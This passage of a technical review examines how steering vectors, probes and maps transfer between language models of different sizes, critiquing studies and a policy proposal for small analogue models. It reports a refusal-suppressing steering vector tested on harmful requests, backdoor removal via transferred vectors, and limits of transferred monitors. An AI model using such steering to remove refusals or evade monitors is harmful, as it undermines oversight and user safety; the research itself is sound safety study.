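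The side effects varied by model family. MMLU scores fell by less than 0.5% in Gemma 2 and Mistral but by 1 to 3.7% in Gemma 3. In preliminary tests, Karvonen and Marks had set the activations' scores along the edited directions to zero instead of the midpoint, which could damage Gemma 3 so badly that it no longer gave valid answers. Both versions edit the same two directions out of several thousand, so the number of dimensions can't explain why setting scores to zero did more damage. A likely reason is that it moved every activation away from its normal range, as in the worked example.

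An earlier study used a different method on two smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. According to Karvonen and Marks, it removed a subspace related to race, but this reduced bias by only about half and generalised poorly to other prompt templates. The better results in the larger models could come from differences in method, task or model size.

There is therefore little evidence on how size affects erasure, and the two studies measured different things. Avitan and colleagues measured leakage at several sizes within a family, but they used probes at only one layer and did not test how the edited model behaves. Karvonen and Marks measured decisions and general capability, but their clearest comparison is between model families. Running the hiring test on all four sizes of Gemma 3, and training a nonlinear probe after each edit, would show whether leakage, remaining bias and lost capability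 change together as model size increases.

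## Moving vectors and settings from one model size to another

Researchers often develop a steering vector on a small model because the experiments take less compute, then want the same effect in a large one. They may hope to reuse the direction, the layer and strength that worked, or only the finding that steering can change the behaviour. Each of these can succeed or fail separately. For example, a direction can keep its meaning in a larger model but need twice the strength, and a behaviour can be steerable in both models even though the small model's vector has no effect in the large one.

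### Mapping one residual stream onto another

A vector from a small model usually doesn't fit into a larger one because their residual streams differ in width. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers per token and Gemma 2 9B has 3,584. Padding the shorter vector with zeros wouldn't help, because each model learns its own directions for concepts during training, so the hundredth number can mean different things even in two models of equal width.

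The usual solution is to run the same text through both models. If they share a tokenizer, every token gives a pair of activations, $h_S$ from the source model and $h_T$ from the target. Researchers then fit a matrix $A$ and a constant offset $p$ that predict one from the other as closely as possible:

$$h_T \approx A\,h_S + p$$

In the Gemma example, the matrix has 3,584 rows and 2,304 columns, so it also changes the vector's width. The text can be ordinary web pages unrelated to the behaviour, and the same map can then transfer any number of vectors.

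A map from a narrow stream to a wider one can't reach every direction in it. Here the mapped vectors occupy at most 2,304 of the 3,584 dimensions. If the larger model uses the remaining dimensions to represent distinctions that the smaller model doesn't represent, no vector mapped from the smaller model can affect them.

*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such maps preserve. The researchers ran the early layers of one model, mapped the activations into the other model, and ran its later layers on the result. Lower loss means better next-token prediction.

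| Pair | Small model | Large model | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The combined models still predict text, but none does better than the smaller of its two models. In the small-to-large direction, the GPT-2 combination almost matches the small model, while the Gemma combination is clearly worse than either model alone. Moving a steering vector is much less demanding, since the mapping has to preserve only one direction.

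Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted a map without running any text. They took the rows for 100,000 random tokens from both models' output matrices, which hold one row of weights per token, and fitted a matrix from one set to the other. Their reasoning resembles Billa's algebra for the logit lens, in that if a steering vector works by favouring certain tokens, a map that matches those tokens should preserve its effect. When they moved a vector for short-sighted choices from Llama 3 8B to the 3B model, the tokens closest to the moved vector included "simpler" and "immediate".

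Transferring steering between models is an older idea than most work on steering vectors. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) steers with a matrix $W$ that changes each token's score. To transfer $W$, it uses a linear map $H$ from the target model's word embeddings to the source model's, which gives the matrix $H^{\top}WH$. A matrix learned on GPT-2 Large improved results in models with 124 million to 6 billion parameters.

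### The constant offset

The offset $p$ should play no part in moving a steering vector. The two averages behind a CAA vector, $\bar h^{+}$ and $\bar h^{-}$, receive the same offset when mapped, so it cancels in their difference:

$$(A\bar h^{+} + p) - (A\bar h^{-} + p) = A(\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}) = Av$$

The vector (3, 4) from the first section is the difference between the averages (3.5, 5.5) and (0.5, 1.5). If the target's stream is three numbers wide, the matrix turns $(x, y)$ into $(x, y, x+y)$, and the offset is (10, 0, 0), then the two averages become (13.5, 5.5, 9) and (10.5, 1.5, 2), which differ by (3, 4, 7). Multiplying (3, 4) by the matrix gives the same answer. Adding the offset afterwards would give (13, 4, 7), whose cosine similarity with the correct vector is only 0.79. It would also push every other mapped vector in the same irrelevant direction.

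Chen and colleagues omit the offset when mapping steering vectors, *VERS* notes that it cancels, and Lee and colleagues fit a map without one. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, give a formula that adds it. Their mapped vectors still worked, so the offset may be short compared with $Av$, or their code may differ from the formula. Applying the same formula to a random vector would show whether the offset alone has an effect.

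To use a small model's probe on a large model, the researcher maps each of the large model's activations down to the small model's width. Probes take whole activations as input, not differences between activations, so the map must include its offset for the probe's threshold to stay valid. Chen and colleagues moved probes from Pythia 70M to 160M this way. Averaged over eight classification datasets, the transferred probes were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model, though both models are tiny by current standards.

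### Mapped and native vectors in Gemma 2

Bello and colleagues propose that models with the same tokenizer and training data represent the same features, each in its own subspace, so a linear map should connect these subspaces. They tested this on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, fitting the maps on ten million tokens. The important comparison is between a vector mapped from the 2B model and one computed directly in the 9B model.

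For refusal, they computed the vector from 128 harmless and 128 harmful requests, then steered the instruction-tuned models on requests for help with harmful tasks. GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer was harmless. The mapped vector reduced refusals about as much as the native one. But each point on their curves averages only 15 answers, so its standard error can reach 13 percentage points, and a moderate loss in transfer could go unnoticed. They also searched for a layer and strength that worked in each model before fitting the map, so the experiment shows that a direction can transfer, but not that a user could skip the search in the larger model.

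The second test used 13 multiple-choice tasks from Tan and colleagues. For each task and steering strength, Bello and colleagues correlated the 9B model's propensities under the mapped vector with its propensities under the native vector across all questions. The mean correlations ranged from 0.73 for short-sighted choices to 0.98 for the belief that humans aren't watching.

These correlations are weak evidence about steering. Suppose three questions have unsteered propensities of −2, 0 and 3, the native vector raises each by 1, and the mapped vector does nothing. The correlation is still 1, because the questions differ in the same way under both vectors. At a strength of zero, it would be 1 for any vector. Bello and colleagues also report the mean squared difference between the two sets of propensities, which can detect a vector that does nothing. Its average per task ranged from 0.005 to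 0.096, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.07 to 0.31. That is close agreement if the native vector moved the propensity by 2, but not if it moved it by 0.2. Comparing the slopes of the two vectors would show whether they steer equally strongly.

Their evidence for shared features has a similar weakness. They fitted a linear map between the directions of 16,384 SAE latents in each model and found a total error of about 114, far below the error for random matrices. If every latent's direction has length 1, as is common in such autoencoders, the squared lengths sum to 16,384, and the square root of that sum is 128. The fit uses 3,584 numbers to predict each entry, so it would remove 3,584/16,384, or 22%, of the sum even if the two sets were unrelated, leaving an error of $128 \times \sqrt{0.78} \approx 113$. The reported error is therefore about what chance would give, and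 the random matrices may have had larger errors only because their entries were larger. A poor fit wouldn't count against the hypothesis either, because latents with the same index in the two autoencoders need not correspond.

Chen and colleagues used the same two models, without instruction tuning, to switch answers from English to another European language. They computed a vector for each language from 100 translated sentence pairs and tested it on 163 prompts that didn't ask for that language. The mapped vectors worked on average, but some did about as well as the native vectors while others had almost no effect. Transfer tended to work better for more common languages. It was weaker for instructions about the format of an answer.

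Chen and colleagues found a related split when they moved SAE latents from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. Latents for sentence structure, such as one for the last comma in a list, mostly kept their function. Latents for meaning tended to transfer either very well or very badly. They suggest this may be because larger models use some of their extra dimensions for finer distinctions of meaning.

### From 1.7 to 235 billion parameters

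*VERS* covers a much larger range. It derives a steering direction from Qwen3 1.7B using a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other rebuilds the activation from the description. Ihor Vitenko took 35 points where the 1.7B model was about to express doubt about its reasoning and edited each description to predict an ordinary next step. He used the average change in the rebuilt activations as the steering direction. He then fitted a linear map from the 1.7B model to each larger Qwen3 model, using about 46,700 pairs of activations per map, and added the mapped direction at paragraph breaks.

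The table gives strength relative to the activation's length. The random direction went through the same map. The accuracy changes are for competition problems, which are harder than the questions used to measure the savings.

| Model | Steered layer | Strength | Tokens saved | Tokens saved, random direction | Accuracy change, competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B (source) | 20 of 28 | 1.00 | 30.2% | – | −7.0 points |
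| 8B | 26 of 36 | 0.75 | 31.9% | −6.6% | −3.2 points |
| 30B | 34 of 48 | 0.75 | 30.2% | −7.2% | −5.4 points |
| 235B | 67 of 94 | 1.50 | 35.1% | −3.5% (other questions) | −5.6 points |

Random directions made the answers longer, so the shorter answers come from the transferred direction, not from the map or from disturbing the model. This is the best evidence that a direction can still work after a large change in model size. Accuracy on hard problems fell at every size, so the harm transferred too.

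The savings are similar partly because of how Vitenko chose the strengths. For each larger model, he tried several on development questions, discarded those that reduced accuracy too much, and kept the one whose saving was closest to the 1.7B model's. A suitable strength existed at every size, but this doesn't establish that the models are equally easy to steer.

Mapping a vector to another model can weaken it. Vitenko's plain difference-of-means direction saved 26.7% of tokens in the 8B model when he built it there, but 22.0% when he built it in the 1.7B model and mapped it to the 8B model. In the 30B model, the mapped version did not meet his accuracy limit on the development questions at any strength he tried. The direction from edited descriptions did better than both in the 8B model, so a good direction mapped from a small model can work better than a worse one built in the large model.

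He also built the edited-description direction from the larger models' own activations, and it was almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. But this wasn't an independent native vector, because the small model's autoencoder still described and rebuilt the activations, with the linear maps on either side.

#### Reading compared with steering

The autoencoder transferred less well than the direction. It reconstructed 0.632 of the variance in the 1.7B model's activations on web and chat text. It reconstructed only 0.334 in the 8B model and 0.386 in the 30B model through the maps. Most of the additional loss came from putting the activation into words, because mapping the larger models' activations down to the small width and back without text preserved 0.584 in the 8B model and 0.686 in the 30B model.

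Predicting a larger model's activation from the 1.7B model's activation on the same text is harder. The linear map explained 0.437 of the variance in the 8B model and 0.500 in the 30B model. A small neural network, which can also learn nonlinear relationships, explained only 0.465 and 0.512. Both methods left about half of the variance unexplained, but the steering direction still worked.

Vitenko looked at points where the 1.7B model and the larger model were given the same text but differed in how likely they were to express doubt next. Descriptions of the larger model's activations reflected this difference only weakly, with rank correlations of 0.07 to 0.19, and mostly described the shared text. A monitor transferred from a small model could therefore miss whatever is specific to the large one, which is what a safety researcher would most want to know.

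### Retuning strength and layer

A map gives the steering direction but not the strength. A vector of length 5 is a 10% push on activations of length 50 but only a 2.5% push on activations of length 200. The map can also change the vector's length. A map fitted by least squares tends to make vectors too short because it leaves out whatever it can't predict. *VERS* therefore rescales the vector after mapping it, as do Chen and colleagues, who then set the strength from the large model's activations on text in the target language. Their transferred vectors therefore still need some data from the large model.

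Lee and colleagues had to change the steering strength within the GPT-2 family. To reduce toxic text, they used a multiplier of 20 in the small, medium and large models but only 4 in XL. Hao and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B instead needed about three times as much strength as the 8B model, so no rule based on parameter count would have predicted both results.

Steering strength still needs tuning when the steering vector is scaled to the activation's length. *VERS* scales its vectors this way and still uses strengths from 0.75 to 1.50, which fall and then rise as model size increases. The margin for error can also be narrow. At a strength of 2 instead of 1.5, the 235B model reached its token limit in 39% of attempts at competition problems, which Vitenko attributes to loops.

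The same relative depth is a reasonable first guess for the layer in a model of a different size. Vitenko steered every model at about 70% of its depth without tuning this choice. When he checked the 8B model, layers 22 to 30 gave similar results, but layer 18, at half depth, was too weak. Reusing layer 20 from the source model would therefore have put the vector near the edge of the range that worked. However, the best relative depth for evaluation-awareness probes differed between model sizes.

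*Can abstract concepts from LLM improve SLM performance?* (2025) uses a cruder method to move vectors from large models to small ones. It pairs layers by number, so layer 10 of the source steers layer 10 of the target, and it ignores unmatched layers. With an 80-layer source and a 32-layer target, the target's last layer would receive a vector from only 40% of the way through the source. The paper reports gains despite this and leaves better pairing to future work. But it chooses the steering strength on validation data, and it proposes running the model at several strengths and taking the most common answer. Voting can raise accuracy without steering, so that version should be compared with an unsteered model that uses the same number of votes.

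The choice of which layers to pair matters less when a map is fitted between the two models. Bello and colleagues say they chose layers at similar relative depths, but their training settings list layer 20 for both models, which is 77% of the way through Gemma 2 2B and 48% of the way through the 9B model. Chen and colleagues paired layer 20 of the smaller model with layer 33 of the larger one, which is 79% of the way through, because the activations at those layers were the most strongly correlated. Both pairings produced vectors that steered the 9B model, probably because each layer adds its output to a running total and much of the information is present at both depths.

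### Knowing that a concept is steerable

A concept that can be steered in one model may also be steerable in another, even when the vector doesn't transfer. For example, each Gemma 2 model could be steered with its own vectors towards the languages that failed to transfer. A researcher who tested the 9B model only with the 2B model's vectors would have wrongly concluded that it couldn't be steered towards them. Tan and colleagues also built new vectors in each model when they found a shared ranking of behaviours across two unrelated models. Screening concepts on a small model can therefore save effort, but a concept that does well there still needs a vector built in the large model, or at least a check against one.

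### The proposal for small analogue models

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a public policy under which any laboratory releasing a frontier model would also release a small open "analog model" within one to three months. The analogue would have 0.5 to 5% of the large model's parameters, and would be trained on the same data and distilled from the large model (trained to imitate its outputs). They estimate that an 8-billion-parameter analogue would cost under $100,000, or about 0.1% of a frontier model's training budget. Outside researchers could develop steering vectors, probes and other safety tools on the analogue, and the laboratory could then apply them to the full model.

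The case for this depends on the claim that such tools transfer reliably. Upadhyay and colleagues cite two studies of steering. The first removed a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Its lead author, Narmeen Oozeer, also co-wrote the proposal. According to the proposal, vectors from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model cut the trigger rate from about 100% to below 5% in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama. For seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, transferred vectors were usually within 5 to 10% of native ones.

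Bello and colleagues note that Oozeer's study mainly used a nonlinear map, reported mixed or negative results for linear ones, and trained the maps on the same data as the steering vectors. A map trained that way may not work for a behaviour it wasn't fitted for. Within Qwen3, the neural network in *VERS* hardly improved on the linear map, so the difficulty with linear maps may come from the training data or from crossing model families, where different tokenizers make it harder to pair activations.

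The proposal describes the second study, by Lee and colleagues, too favourably. It says that token embeddings have almost the same geometry in models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues found this for Llama 3's output weights, but the input embeddings of the 8B and 70B models were only weakly similar to those of the smaller models, and similarity was also weak across Gemma 2's sizes. The proposal also says that vectors from the 1B and 3B models reproduce the full effect of the 8B model's own vectors at every strength, whereas Lee and colleagues claim only similar trends in most cases. The proposal doesn't mention that GPT-2 XL needed a different strength.

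The size gaps are a more serious problem. An analogue of an 8-billion-parameter model would have between 40 and 400 million parameters, so even the smallest Llama in Lee's study would be too large. The table compares source and target sizes in the steering studies, using nominal parameter counts.

| Study | Source | Target | Source as share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oozeer's study (cited in the proposal) | 0.5B | 1.5B and 3B | 33% and 17% |
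| Lee and colleagues (cited in the proposal) | 1B and 3B | 8B | 13% and 38% |
| Bello and colleagues | 2B | 9B | 22% |
| *VERS* | 1.7B | 8B | 21% |
| *VERS* | 1.7B | 30B | 5.7% |
| *VERS* | 1.7B | 235B | 0.7% |

Neither study cited for the proposal tested a size gap as large as the policy would allow. Only the last row falls within the 0.5 to 5% range. It supports the proposal, since one direction transferred from a source model 0.7% the size of the target, but it covers only one behaviour in one model family, on mathematics problems. If we count only the parameters that the 235B model uses per token, the source is 7.7% of the target's size, which is outside the range. Bello and colleagues list very large size gaps among their open questions.

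The proposal's general arguments don't fill this gap. Upadhyay and colleagues argue that the effects of an intervention should be predictable because capabilities improve smoothly with size. But the strength needed to steer a model can rise and fall with size, as it did in *VERS*, even when test scores rise smoothly. They concede that research on transfer is at an early stage and that some behaviours may appear only in frontier models. A vector against such a behaviour couldn't come from a smaller model that lacks it.

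An analogue would share the large model's training data and learn from its outputs, which might make the two models' activations easier to match than those of the separately trained models in these studies. However, fitting a map on text requires activations from both models, and outsiders would have only the analogue. The laboratory would have to fit the map, tune the layer and strength, and measure the side effects on the full model, or give others enough access to do so. The policy would therefore need to require laboratories to run and publish these tests.
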